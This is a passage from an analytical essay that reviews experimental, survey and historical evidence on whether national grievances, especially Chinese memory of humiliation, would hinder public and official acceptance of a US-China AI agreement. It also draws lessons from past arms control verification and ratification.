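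How quickly the effect fades matters for the same reason. Daniel Mattingly and Elaine Yao (2022) showed more than 6,800 Chinese respondents real propaganda videos, including clips from television dramas, and found that anti-foreign attitudes could stay higher for up to a week. Regular viewers could therefore see another episode before the effect of the last one wears off.

### Humiliation and the cost of conflict

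Xu and Zhao mostly measured beliefs about other countries, while Masterson studied how humiliation changes what people will do. National humiliations are hard to study directly because people also learn something about the enemy from a lost war or a surrendered province. He therefore used personal humiliation, assuming that the emotion works in much the same way whatever its cause.

In his first experiment, in 2018, 804 American adults each wrote about a time they had felt humiliated, a time they had felt ashamed, or their last trip to the grocery store. They then read about a country that had invaded a smaller neighbour, and said whether American troops should push the invader back. Some read that intervention would be "very costly", others that it would be "not very costly". On a scale from 0 to 1, high cost reduced support for intervention by 0.079 on average. Humiliation raised support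 by 0.076 when the cost was high, almost cancelling that reduction, and had no significant effect when the cost was low. Shame had no such effect, so feeling bad doesn't by itself explain the result. The 0.076 covers only the part of the essay's effect that operated through the humiliation people reported, and it is valid only if nothing else drove both their humiliation and their support for intervention.

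Masterson then ran a laboratory game with 196 participants at a university in the American Midwest. Paired players received $6 each if neither attacked. In the high-cost version, an attacker could earn at most $5, so attacking never paid. Participants who had written about humiliation attacked more often in this version, by at most about three percentage points. The effect was in the same direction as in the survey, but it was small when real money was involved.

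If national humiliation works in this way, it would change the payoffs in Kydd's game. Suppose humiliation makes a benign player less sensitive to the harm of conflict, so that it values mutual defection at 0.5 instead of 0. The trust it needs to cooperate in the main round rises from 50 to 60 percent, although its opinion of the other side hasn't changed. For AI, mutual defection means an unrestrained race, and a humiliated government might give too little weight to the danger to both sides. This is speculative, because Masterson's participants were thinking about war, which is much more vivid than a race to train AI models.

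Masterson could not repeat the experiment in China because questions about hypothetical international crises, still possible in 2016, had become too politically sensitive. *Catching Fire* (Masterson 2024) instead analysed more than 1.6 billion posts on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. When users posted about national humiliation, their followers became more likely to do the same, and to post about using military force and maintaining territorial disputes. Followers may partly be reacting to the same news as the people they follow, which is difficult to rule out without an experiment. Still, the data come from people's ordinary behaviour, and they suggest that a grievance can spread without a government pushing it at every step.

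### Whether trust can be raised

Eunbin Chung tried to increase trust. In *Pride, Not Prejudice*, she argues that people who feel secure in their national identity become less defensive towards old enemies. She recruited 1,118 students at universities in China, Japan and South Korea. Some read a list of nineteen values, such as honesty or working hard, then chose the one they thought most important to their compatriots and wrote about why it mattered. Others did the same exercise with flavours of jelly bean.

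The students then played a trust game. Each received 100 tokens and could send any number to a partner from one of the other two countries. The experimenter tripled the tokens sent, and the partner could return some of them. Sending more is a sign of trust, because a selfish partner would keep everything. The students believed their partner was a real foreigner, but it was a computer program that returned half of the tripled amount.

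Students who had affirmed their national identity sent about three more tokens out of 100. They also gave more trusting answers to questions about the other country's government and people, by 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 0.15 standard deviations, similar to the effect of Xu and Zhao's textbook passage on victim sentiment. These questions were asked only in Japan and South Korea, because Chung had to remove them to get permission for the study in China. Her main estimate from the game excludes the 189 of 1,046 players who sent all 100 tokens. Excluding people because of how they responded can distort a result, although the exercise had no clear effect on who sent all 100.

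Chung argues that the direction of these effects matters more than their size, since many scholars expect stronger national identity to reduce trust in foreigners. That is a reasonable defence of her theory, but diplomats would need a larger effect that lasted beyond the experimental session. In Xu and Zhao's study, by contrast, an appeal to national pride made people who read about an Olympic volleyball victory, if anything, more suspicious. This may be because the victory was a win over other countries, while the values Chung chose involved no comparison with them.

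Japan colonised Korea and invaded China, yet Chung found that Japanese and South Korean students trusted each other more than either trusted China. In the game, players overall trusted Japanese partners most and Chinese partners least. Chung suggests that China's growing power worries its neighbours more than Japan's past does, and that young people who enjoy Japanese culture may differ from their elders. The unsettled grievance did not prevent trust, at least among students playing for small sums.

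Agreement about the past didn't predict trust much either. Chung asked participants whether they accepted a shared interpretation that blamed the region's suffering on the imperialist world order of the time, not on one country alone. Japanese and South Korean students who agreed were no more trusting of each other's countries or of China. However, her analysis controlled for how much they liked the other country, which would hide some of the effect if a shared view of history makes people like a neighbour more. In the trust game, people who fully agreed sent more tokens, but the difference was only marginally significant.

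Other experiments suggest that trust is easier to lower than to raise. In *Is Bad Always Stronger Than Good?*, Liang (2026) gave 1,973 Chinese participants either a news story about a restaurant manager who reused old cooking oil, a story about a conscientious street seller, or no story. The bad story lowered trust in people generally by 0.43 standard deviations, and the good one raised it by 0.23. If this pattern in trust between fellow citizens also holds between countries, a state that has cheated once would need about two equally striking good deeds to make up for it. About 82 percent of the participants had a higher education, so educated Chinese people do respond to new information. That makes it a little more plausible that Xu and Zhao's graduates were unmoved because the passage was familiar.

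### What surveys find on an ordinary day

Surveys can cover what people absorb over a lifetime. Gries and Sanders (2016), in *How Socialization Shapes Chinese Views of America and the World*, used a 2012 survey of urban Chinese to ask why so many distrust foreign countries. Respondents with more schooling trusted and distrusted other countries in ways that were politically or socially appropriate in China, as we would expect if schools teach distrust. But people who stay in school longer differ in many other ways, such as how much news they follow, and Gries and Sanders found that interest in international affairs changed how education and media exposure shaped attitudes. The survey therefore supports the idea that schooling creates distrust, but it doesn't separate the effect of history lessons from that of everything else educated people encounter.

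In *Chinese Citizens’ Trust in Japan and South Korea*, Li, Wang and Chen tested historical memory more directly by surveying residents of four Chinese cities. The best predictor of trust in either country was generalised trust, the belief that other nations usually have benign intentions. People with more generalised trust were also more likely to support cooperation between states. Nationalism and historical memory had little or no effect after controlling for generalised trust.

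This is the best evidence against the view that historical grievance drives distrust between states. Japan invaded China and South Korea did not, so if memory of the war were the main source of distrust, it should have clearly affected opinions of Japan. Generalised trust was the strongest predictor of opinions of both countries.

This result may not be final, because memory could lower trust in Japan by making people suspicious of foreigners in general. To use invented numbers, if a strong memory of humiliation lowers generalised trust by 0.5 points, and each point of generalised trust raises trust in Japan by 0.4 points, then memory lowers trust in Japan by 0.2 points. But a regression that holds generalised trust fixed compares only people who are equally suspicious of foreigners, so it would estimate the effect of memory as zero. In the Chinese story of humiliation, several foreign powers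 are to blame, so this kind of indirect effect is quite likely.

A survey of one country also can't detect the effect of something everyone there shares. If all Chinese schoolchildren learned the same story and believed it equally, the story could make the whole country more suspicious without explaining why some citizens are more suspicious than others.

Present injuries may cause more distrust than past ones. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) describes three survey experiments in China in which information about American protectionism reduced support for trade. Parallel experiments found the same effect on support for technology cooperation, and an experiment in Argentina found it for trade, so the effect doesn't require a story of national humiliation. Part of the reaction was a wish to retaliate against the United States specifically. Chip controls could plausibly provoke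 the same reaction even in people who don't know about historical grievances such as the Opium War.

*Harnessing the Masses* (Yue 2021) concludes that the Chinese state can mobilise nationalism behind hawkish policies in favourable circumstances, such as territorial disputes, but that blind patriotism doesn't fully explain public opinion. People could hold views of history other than the official one, but brief corrections seem to have limited effect. According to PoliSciData, a political science teaching site, one study found that most Chinese people overestimate their country's historical achievements, and that correcting them didn't significantly change how strongly they identified with China.

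### Old wars, trust and trade

People in one country share the same story about its past, so some studies compare countries or regions with different histories. Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales (2009) used surveys that asked Europeans how much they trusted people from other European countries. Pairs of countries that had spent more years at war with each other over the past millennium trusted each other less, even after allowing for how trustworthy Europeans in general considered each country. Countries that trusted each other less also invested less in each other and traded less, particularly in goods whose quality is hard for the buyer to judge.

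This shows that war can affect trust for a very long time, but not that these effects prevent agreements. The countries in these surveys include France and Germany, which signed the treaty creating Euratom, a nuclear body with its own inspectors, twelve years after the Second World War. According to Chung, the French already saw West Germany as a security partner by the early 1960s, although West German schools and politicians still focused mostly on their own country's suffering. If Chung is right, a common enemy and shared interests can produce cooperation before the grievance is settled.

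Yi Che, Julan Du, Yi Lu and Zhigang Tao (2015) found that Chinese regions where more civilians died during the Japanese invasion of 1937 to 1945 receive less Japanese investment today and trade less with Japan. Chinese schools teach much the same national history everywhere, so this difference probably comes from local memory, or from some lasting difference between the places where the fighting was worst and the rest of the country. Japanese companies may also avoid regions where they expect hostility, whether or not they would meet any.

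Two other studies of China and Japan found mixed economic effects when old disputes flared up. Raymond Fisman, Yasushi Hamao and Yongxiang Wang (2014) found that when relations worsened in 2005, after a quarrel over Japanese history textbooks, and again in 2010, shares in Japanese companies with more business in China did worse than others, as did shares in Chinese companies with more business in Japan. But Christina Davis and Sophie Meunier (2011) found that political tensions between the two countries had not reduced overall trade or investment. The damage investors feared mostly did not show up in the totals, perhaps because companies that have already built factories and supply chains are reluctant to abandon them. An AI agreement would lack that protection at first, since neither side would have invested much in it yet.

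Trade is also an imperfect guide to treaties. Mild dislike of a country can reduce trade when thousands of companies and customers each act on it. A treaty depends on a few officials, who may set aside mild dislike if the agreement is worth enough to them, or refuse any agreement if they fear a public reaction.

### Why the results disagree

An experiment such as Xu and Zhao's measures how invoking a memory affects people's opinions. Participants read about the Boxers and, minutes later, answer questions about foreign governments. Li and colleagues' survey measures how far differences in memory explain people's opinions when nobody has brought the subject up. Both results can be correct if the grievance usually has little effect on opinions until a politician, a film or a crisis reminds people of it.

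Events in 2012 fit this explanation. China and Japan have disputed the Senkaku Islands, which China calls the Diaoyu, in roughly the same form since the 1970s, and for most of that time the dispute caused little unrest. Then the Japanese government bought some of the islands from their private owner, and thousands of people protested in at least 68 Chinese cities. Masterson uses this case in *How Emotional Contagion Could Lead to Conflict with China*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, to argue that claims that simmer for decades can suddenly become urgent as anger spreads from person to person.

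If grievances behave this way, a poll taken in a quiet year would underestimate how much they could hinder an AI agreement, and an experiment that uses a stirring text would overestimate their effect on routine negotiations. Grievances would matter most when the agreement is in the news, such as during a ratification campaign or after a false alarm about a secret training run. A person can distrust a country and still want a deal with it, so measuring distrust doesn't show whether people would reject a particular agreement.

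The experiments also don't show how much reminding it takes to create distrust. Participants in Xu and Zhao's study read one passage and no counterarguments, while people in real debates hear many messages on both sides. A government that wanted an agreement could also stay silent about the past, as Beijing did with Japan for decades, or tell a different story. The shift from victimhood to victory that Chang describes might make a compromise easier to defend, because a victor has less reason to fear another humiliation, but it could equally make concessions look unnecessary.

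### What the research leaves open about officials

Few of these participants negotiate treaties or judge intelligence about compliance. Kertzer's meta-analysis of elites and the public does not show whether the two groups have the same memories or respond to the same reminders. Officials also have information, advisers and years of dealing with their counterparts, any of which could outweigh a reminder of the past.

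Masterson thinks historical memory affects leaders too, since they grew up with the same stories as everyone else. He cites a hawkish speech on Taiwan that Zhu Rongji, then China's premier, gave in 2000, which the historian Sulmaan Wasif Khan attributes to nationalist lessons from childhood. In a post for The Journal of Politics Blog, Masterson also quotes President Jiang Zemin, who said that when he heard NATO bombs had struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, he was so angry that "my mind went completely blank". Such accounts are weak evidence because leaders may find it useful to appear angry, and Jiang was reacting to a new attack rather than a historical one.

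The evidence on American officials is better, though it concerns career pressure more than historical memory. Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than 50 people in Washington's foreign policy community and surveyed nearly 500. They found that views on China varied noticeably, contrary to the common belief in a rigid consensus. But about a quarter of survey respondents had noticed professional pressure to sound more hawkish, and many feared that their views or ties to China would make them seem naive or compromised.

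This pressure could obstruct an AI agreement even if few of the officials involved held a grievance. An analyst who thinks a gap in a Chinese data centre's power records is probably innocent might hesitate to say so, and superiors would then receive advice that overstates their staff's suspicion. Chinese officials may face similar pressure, and may also be accused of repeating the concessions of the century of humiliation, but researchers can't easily survey them about it. No experiment in any country seems to have shown officials the same ambiguous inspection report with and without a reminder of the other side's past, which would be the most direct test of whether historical memory changes how governments judge compliance.

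## Evidence on whether publics accept agreements with an old enemy

Officials who are ready to sign an AI agreement still need others at home to accept it. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which a negotiator bargains with a foreign government and with the domestic groups that must approve the deal. He used the term "win-set" for the range of deals that a country's domestic groups would accept. Two governments can reach an agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

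Suppose the United States and China have agreed on everything except how many inspections of its data centres each country must allow every year. The numbers here are invented. American senators will reject any treaty with fewer than ten inspections because they think China could cheat. Chinese leaders can accept up to fifteen, so any number from ten to fifteen would work. If memories of foreign intrusion make inspections harder to defend in China, and the most its leaders dare accept falls to eight, no deal is possible, even if both negotiators want one and each expects the other to comply.

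A small win-set can also help a negotiator, who may get better terms by saying that the public would never accept a concession, so governments have a reason to exaggerate how angry their people are. According to Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific*, Beijing often says that popular nationalism limits its options for compromise, although the Communist Party has extensive means of controlling opinion. A government's own claims are therefore poor evidence that a grievance makes agreement politically impossible.

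### Hawks, doves and voters

President Richard Nixon, a fervent anti-communist, visited communist China in 1972 and won wide approval at home, which led to the saying that only Nixon could go to China. The usual explanation is that voters know less than the president about a rival's intentions, so they consider who is proposing the deal. A hawk, who generally prefers confrontation, would presumably want a deal only if the facts supported it, while a dove, who generally prefers cooperation, might want one whatever the rival was planning.

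Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested this reasoning in a series of survey experiments. In one (described for general readers in Mattes and Weeks 2018), a representative sample of 1,200 Americans read about a fictional president in 2027, when the United States and China were competing in the Arctic and relations were very tense. The researchers randomly varied whether the president was a hawk or a dove, and whether he withdrew troops and cancelled exercises in the Arctic or left things as they were. Withdrawing raised disapproval of a dove by 35 percentage points and of a hawk by only 12. Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage, respondents punished both kinds of president, the dove more heavily. If China responded with friendship, the hawk gained approval and the dove still lost it.

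An AI treaty would probably hurt a president less than this, since the fictional president made a concession and got nothing in return. But the scenario included no past injury. A grievance could make every president's task harder, or it could hurt doves most, because opponents could accuse them of forgetting what the rival did.

A hawkish reputation can reassure voters at home but worry people abroad. In spring 2021, researchers asked 2,186 American adults to imagine that a Russian leader had closed one of Russia's seven Arctic bases. About 30 percent wanted the United States to close some of its own bases when the leader was a hawk, and the share was 16 points higher when he was a dove. Another 2,389 Americans read that Russia was the stronger power in the Arctic and would remain so after closing one base. Fewer than 20 percent wanted to reciprocate, whether the leader was a hawk or a dove.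 Support rose to 44 percent if Russia closed seven of its nine bases, which made the United States the stronger power there. If people think about AI as they do about bases, the public in the trailing country may reject a pause that keeps their country behind, even if the leading country seems sincere.

Goldfien (2025) argues in *To Agree or Not to Agree* that whether a hawk or a dove does better at making a deal with an adversary depends on whether voters can remove the leader. In a democracy, a hawk's credibility at home matters most. An autocrat doesn't have to persuade voters, and the senior figures who might remove an autocrat tend to know as much about foreign affairs as the autocrat does, so being a hawk doesn't make a leader more convincing to them. An autocratic dove is free to pursue a deal and is also a more attractive partner for the other side. Goldfien's two cases, Ronald Reagan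 with Mikhail Gorbachev and Israel's Menachem Begin with Egypt's Anwar Sadat, both paired a democratic hawk with an autocratic dove.

Both cases succeeded, so they don't show how often this pairing fails or how often others work. But Egypt and Israel fought a war in 1973 and signed a peace treaty in 1979, which is strong evidence that a recent and bitter grievance doesn't always rule out agreement. Compromise can still be dangerous for an autocrat. Islamist officers assassinated Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, in 1981, partly because of the treaty.

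### The price of ratification

An American treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) argue in *The Ratification Premium* that dovish presidents can also win those votes, but have to offer more in return. In their formal model, a sufficiently dovish president wants to cut weapons whether or not the adversary does, so the senator with the deciding vote learns nothing from the proposal about whether the adversary would comply. An endorsement from a hawkish colleague who has seen the intelligence is much more informative, because that colleague would normally oppose a bad treaty.

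The president can win this endorsement with concessions, usually more military spending in areas that the treaty doesn't cover. Other senators can still learn something from the size of the concessions, because a hawk who knows that the adversary will cheat demands more.

Kreps and colleagues compared two pairs of nuclear agreements with Moscow.

| Agreement | President | Main concession to hawks | Outcome |
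|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon, Republican | Money for a submarine and a bomber, which his administration wanted anyway | Approved 88–2 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter, Democrat | An offer of higher defence spending | Withdrawn in 1980 |
| SORT, 2002 | George W. Bush, Republican | Nothing substantial | Approved 95–0 |
| New START, 2010 | Obama, Democrat | A major modernisation of nuclear weapons | Approved 71–26 |

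Jimmy Carter came close to winning the support of Sam Nunn, a hawkish senator from his own party, for the SALT II arms control treaty. Then the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and senators decided that they couldn't trust the Soviets, whatever concessions Carter was willing to make. A crisis over Taiwan could cause an AI agreement to fail in the same way, even if both sides were complying.

All the Republican senators who voted on SORT supported it, compared with 32 percent for New START eight years later. The presidents came from different parties, but the treaties also differed, since New START had its own inspections and SORT had none. Kreps and colleagues also acknowledge that a senator's hawkishness is hard to tell apart from a wish to deny the other party a victory. For an AI agreement, the motive may not matter, because political polarisation makes ratification harder in either case.

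The record since 1945 is encouraging. Kreps and colleagues list 15 major arms control agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia both signed in that period. Washington approved 13 of them, though two of those took more than a decade. Most of the 15 date from the Cold War, when few Americans trusted Moscow. But presidents rarely sign treaties they expect the Senate to reject, so a list of signed treaties overstates how often a deal with an enemy is acceptable.

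Carter and Obama offered extra defence spending to win hawkish votes for arms treaties with Moscow, which doesn't seem to have objected to the spending. A president who needed such votes for an AI treaty would probably have to offer something comparable, such as more money for military AI or tighter controls on chip exports. Beijing might well object to tighter chip controls, which would affect the balance that an AI agreement would try to hold steady.

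Endorsers may also be scarce. Some of the American professionals whom Cerny and Truex interviewed spoke of "hawkflation", or pressure to sound tougher on China, and an expert who feels that pressure will hesitate to vouch for a deal with it. A president could avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but a successor could abandon it much more easily than a treaty.

### Accusations of broken promises

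Opponents of an AI agreement can argue that the other country breaks its promises. Schweinberger (2022), in *How promise breaking in trade rhetoric shapes attitudes toward bilateral US-China trade*, tested the effect of this kind of claim on 4,181 people in the United States and China in November 2020. Respondents read that their country was considering a trade agreement with an ally, an adversary, an unnamed country or the other country in the study. Some also read that this partner had a history of keeping its trade promises, some that it had a history of breaking them, and the rest read nothing about its record. In every version, the partner had pledged to honour the new agreement. Respondents then rated their support from −3 (strongly oppose) to 3 (strongly support).

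American support for a deal with China averaged about 1.1 when respondents were told nothing about China's record, and about −0.1 when they read that it had broken promises. Support for a deal with an ally fell by the same amount, from about 1.6 to 0.4. Schweinberger describes the average fall among Americans as about 30 percent, which seems low given these figures. A record of keeping promises raised support much less than a record of breaking them lowered it. Chinese respondents reacted in the same directions, though the contrast was somewhat weaker. Schweinberger estimates that perceived trustworthiness explains around 60 percent of the difference in support between a good and a bad record among Americans, and around 40 percent among Chinese respondents.

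In a second experiment, respondents chose between two proposed trade agreements that differed in several ways at once. Chinese respondents chose a partner with a good trade record about 63 percent of the time and one with a bad record 38 percent of the time. Whether the partner was an ally (48 percent) or an adversary (44 percent) mattered much less. In both countries, respondents were also about ten percentage points less likely to choose a partner that had broken promises on military affairs or human rights than one that had kept them. An AI agreement could therefore lose support because of a dispute over an unrelated issue.

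These results bear more on recent conduct than on old injuries. A broken trade promise is direct evidence about whether a country will keep the next one, whereas the Opium War is weak evidence about how anyone alive would treat a limit on training runs. As in the textbook experiment, respondents saw no rebuttal to what they read, which probably exaggerates its effect. Even after this one-sided message, Americans were roughly neutral about a trade deal with China, not firmly opposed. A security agreement might be harder to accept, because people may think cheating on it would be more dangerous.

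A dispute with one country can also reduce public support for cooperation with others. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* describes experiments in China in which the wish to retaliate against the United States explained only a small part of the fall in support for trade. This suggests that people had become less supportive of trade with other countries too. If an AI agreement with Washington collapsed amid accusations, the Chinese public might become warier of similar agreements with any country.

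### How tightly opinion binds Chinese leaders

Drawing on five surveys, Weiss found that Chinese attitudes were more hawkish than dovish, and that younger people, internet users and elites were more hawkish than others. *Public opinion in China is hardening on America and Taiwan* reports a more recent survey in which 62 percent backed retaliation in the trade war even at a cost to China, and only 4 percent supported negotiating over export controls on chips. Someone who rejects talks about chip controls might still accept an AI safety agreement. But if Beijing insists on looser controls as part of the deal, these attitudes seem unfavorable to a compromise.

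In 2024, however, Chinese views of America had been more evenly split. Schools had been teaching the century of humiliation for decades by then, so it can't explain the change by itself. Something more recent must have caused the shift, presumably the trade war and state media's coverage of it.

Polls in China are also hard to interpret because people may not feel safe answering honestly. More than 90 percent of respondents say they support the Communist Party when asked directly. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, researchers gave people a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with, which hides their answer to any single one. Measured this way, support was between 50 and 70 percent. If some respondents also give the Party's view on foreign policy, measured opposition to a deal with Washington could shrink quickly once the Party had signed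 one.

Several experiments suggest that Chinese leaders can persuade the public to accept a compromise. In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2018) presented Chinese respondents with a hypothetical conflict with Japan in 2015, and compared approval of a leader who only made concessions with approval of one who also used one of five strategies. Four of the strategies raised approval: threatening economic sanctions instead of force, appealing to China's peaceful identity, citing the harm conflict would do to development, and accepting United Nations mediation. The fifth, backing down in response to American military threats, lowered approval, especially among nationalists and hawks. Japan is the country the Chinese have most reason to resent, so the public seems willing to accept concessions despite historical grievance, unless they are made under duress.

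*Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe, 2019) examines how Chinese leaders' rhetoric affects public approval. Citizens disapproved more of inaction if the government had first explicitly threatened to use force. But they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government never carried out. They also approved more when the government justified restraint by promising success later, and when it stressed the injustices that China had suffered at foreign hands. The last result suggests that a leader may be able to satisfy the public by invoking past humiliation and still compromise, provided that nobody has promised a specific act of revenge.

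Beijing can also calm the public by stopping protests. *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (Weiss 2013) argues that allowing an anti-foreign protest shows other governments how vulnerable the leadership is at home, because protests are risky and costly to repress once begun. Stopping one early suggests that the leadership wants to keep its freedom to compromise. The government allowed protests after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, but prevented them after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001. The public was probably ready to be angry both times.

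These findings come from experiments on territorial disputes and military crises, in which people gave their opinion soon after reading a short text. Outside such experiments, citizens also weigh the costs of a conflict for themselves. Yue finds that their support for hawkish policies may dwindle in some circumstances, which gives leaders a reason to back down. An experiment with no opposing argument is fairly realistic for China, where the Party can keep most criticism of a treaty out of the media. Democratic governments have much less control over the media, as South Korean presidents have learned from their agreements with Japan.

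On this evidence, a grievance rarely seems to fix Chinese opinion against any agreement. Leaders can arouse it or leave it alone, though arousing it has a drawback, because explicit commitments are hard to withdraw. American coercion is more likely than grievance to narrow their choices. A Chinese leader who accepted AI limits after Washington threatened to cut off more technology would have a much harder time at home than one who accepted the same limits through the United Nations.

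### Official apologies

If grievance narrows the range of agreements a country can ratify, an apology might widen it again. Risa Kitagawa and Jonathan Chu (2021) tested government apologies in survey experiments in the United States and Japan. Apologies improved opinion in the country that received them, but in the country that apologised they risked a backlash among nationalists, conservatives and people who didn't consider the other country an important partner.

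An apology can win support abroad and lose it at home, which is Putnam's problem again. Jennifer Lind argued in *Sorry States* (2008) that the backlash at home can cancel the benefit, because the victims hear the denials as well as the apology. Between the United States and China, it is also unclear what an apology would be for. Britain and Japan did most of the damage during the century of humiliation, and Washington is unlikely to apologise for chip controls that it still thinks necessary. An apology could help more in an agreement that included Japan and either South Korea or China, where the public already has a specific wrong in mind.

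### What a poll on an AI agreement would have to ask

Most people will know little about an AI agreement when pollsters first ask about it, so their answers will be a weak guide to what would happen during a ratification fight. Just before the Senate voted on New START, the Pew Research Center found that a majority of Americans supported the treaty, but 52 percent had heard only a little about it and 31 percent had heard nothing. Support from people who know so little can't protect a treaty against determined opponents, though such voters may also not punish senators for approving one.

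Poll answers also depend heavily on what the question mentions. In July 2015, respondents to a Washington Post-ABC News poll of Americans were told that international inspectors would monitor Iran's facilities under the nuclear deal and that sanctions would return if Iran cheated. The deal was supported by 56 percent and opposed by 37 percent. That month, Pew asked people who had heard of the deal whether they approved of it, without describing its terms, and found that 38 percent approved and 48 percent disapproved. The polls differed in other ways, but mentioning inspectors probably increased support, because the inspections would take place in Iran, not the United States.

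Because an AI agreement would be reciprocal, each country's inspectors or instruments might enter the other's data centres. A question such as "Do you support an agreement with China to limit dangerous AI?" doesn't mention foreign inspections at home, which may be the part people like least. A better poll would randomly assign respondents to read about limits alone, limits with inspections in the rival country, or limits with inspections in both countries. Comparing the first two groups would show how much verification reassures people, and comparing the last two would show how much they object to foreign inspectors at home. Reminding half of each group of the other country's past conduct would show how much the grievance reduces support.

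In China, the third version might be especially unpopular, since foreigners' privileges on Chinese soil were part of the humiliation that schools teach. Reciprocity might make the inspections easier to accept, however, because the treaties of the nineteenth century gave China no equivalent rights abroad.

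## Comparative studies of arms control between rivals

Countries with no memory of foreign privileges on their soil have also refused inspectors. Britain did so between the world wars, and in the 1980s American officials decided they could not accept inspections they had themselves proposed to Moscow. Political scientists who compare many arms control negotiations mostly explain such refusals by secrecy, together with the balance of power and the kind of weapon involved. To the extent that they are right, historical grievance explains less.

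### Why arms control is rare

Rivals could often keep the same balance of power for less money by agreeing to arm less, but they rarely do. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is incomplete, because a state can let its rival inspect everything, and with enough monitoring the rival doesn't need to trust it. They therefore ask why states so often refuse to be monitored.

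In their model, one state can try to arm in secret, and its rival can respond by arming or attacking. Each attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success brings the cheat a gain, G, over what it would get if the deal collapsed. If the attempt fails, the rival still detects it with probability τ. Success reveals itself, because the newly armed state will want to bargain from strength. The most that the rival can offer as a reward for compliance is S, the total that both sides save by avoiding an arms race. Leaving aside how much the states discount the future, a deal can deter cheating if

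[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Cheating is deterred when the chance that it ends the deal, multiplied by what the cheat would then lose, is at least as large as the expected gain from cheating minus its cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cheat would lose 10 if the deal ended, would gain 50 from a successful attempt, and that an attempt costs 1. If a secret attempt has a 10 percent chance of succeeding, the rival must detect at least a third of failed attempts to deter it. If the chance of success doubles and nothing else changes, the rival must detect about 88 percent.

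Sometimes spies and satellites are enough to meet this minimum, and the two states can make a deal without inspections, which Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. Otherwise the state has to open itself to monitoring, which may also show its rival where to aim in a war. If it opens too far, the rival will do better by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. This sets a maximum on monitoring, and an open deal is possible only if the minimum is below it. In the example, if the rival would exploit any access that let it detect more than 60 percent of attempts, the deal works when the minimum is a third and fails when it is 88 percent.

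In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if monitoring revealed nothing useful in a war, however tempting it was to cheat. In Kydd's game, low trust alone can prevent cooperation. The results differ because Coe and Vaynman's states know each other's payoffs, so neither has to guess whether the other is benign.

A grievance could still lead a government to set the maximum too low, because it expects its rival to exploit its secrets, or to see violations where there are none. Monitoring in the model never produces a false alarm, but Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain, because the rival might punish a state that had complied.

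### Battleships, missiles and test bans

Coe and Vaynman tested their theory on arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930 limited the great powers' large warships without providing for inspections. Shipyards took years to build a battleship, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work.

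Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspections, because governments could quickly train conscripts and convert civilian aircraft factories to military production. France insisted on inspections, and the Allies had already shown in defeated Germany that inspections could work. But Britain refused to admit inspectors, because they would have seen how low its military stocks had fallen, and France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to protect it against Germany. American officials feared that inspections would reveal too much to Japan about the defence of the Philippines.

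The naval treaties relied on spies to notice any large violation. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank sceptical of arms control, describes how badly this failed with Germany, which had its own naval agreement with Britain. Germany announced the battleship Bismarck at 35,000 tons, but it displaced 41,700. The cruiser Admiral Hipper displaced 14,475 tons instead of 10,000. The British only began to understand the scale of the deception after they sank the Bismarck in 1941. Coe and Vaynman's explanation mostly holds, since no country hid an entire battleship, but ships were much easier to count than to weigh. Data centres pose a similar problem because they are easier to find than to measure.

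During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but signed SALT I in 1972, after satellites had made missile silos easier to monitor. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was harder to verify and required inspections because the missiles it covered were small and mobile. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that Soviet inspectors might learn about American stealth technology and radar. Negotiators settled on inspecting a single production facility, using a sensor that would identify banned missiles leaving the site but would not reveal the design of permitted ones.

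Soviet leaders also came to see inspections as less dangerous because they concluded that their generals were mainly protecting themselves from embarrassment. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) adds that Moscow had earlier feared that openness would make Soviet citizens doubt their system. The perceived risk of inspection therefore depends partly on politics, so grievance could affect it.

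Coe and Vaynman think domestic politics obstructs arms control only because the trade-off between transparency and security is usually severe. The test-ban talks of 1963 suggest that politics matters more. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, and neither came from seismologists. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. A memory of past deception could make a government insist on seven inspections where it might otherwise have accepted five.

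### Agreements in times of political upheaval

*Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman 2026) covers a much wider range of agreements, about 225 since 1713, which is slightly more than the number of wars between states. The book counts as adversaries both states in open rivalry and states on fairly good terms, since an ally may later become an enemy. It includes terms imposed on a defeated country, such as the Treaty of Versailles, and multilateral treaties such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some agreements therefore involve bitter grievances, and others probably involve none.

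Vaynman argues that uncertainty about whether the other side would keep a deal explains both why arms control agreements happen and why some include intrusive inspections while others rely on self-reporting. A government is most uncertain when it thinks the chances are even, and least uncertain when it is nearly sure either way. Leadership changes and public unrest make a rival harder to predict, which moves a government's estimate closer to even odds.

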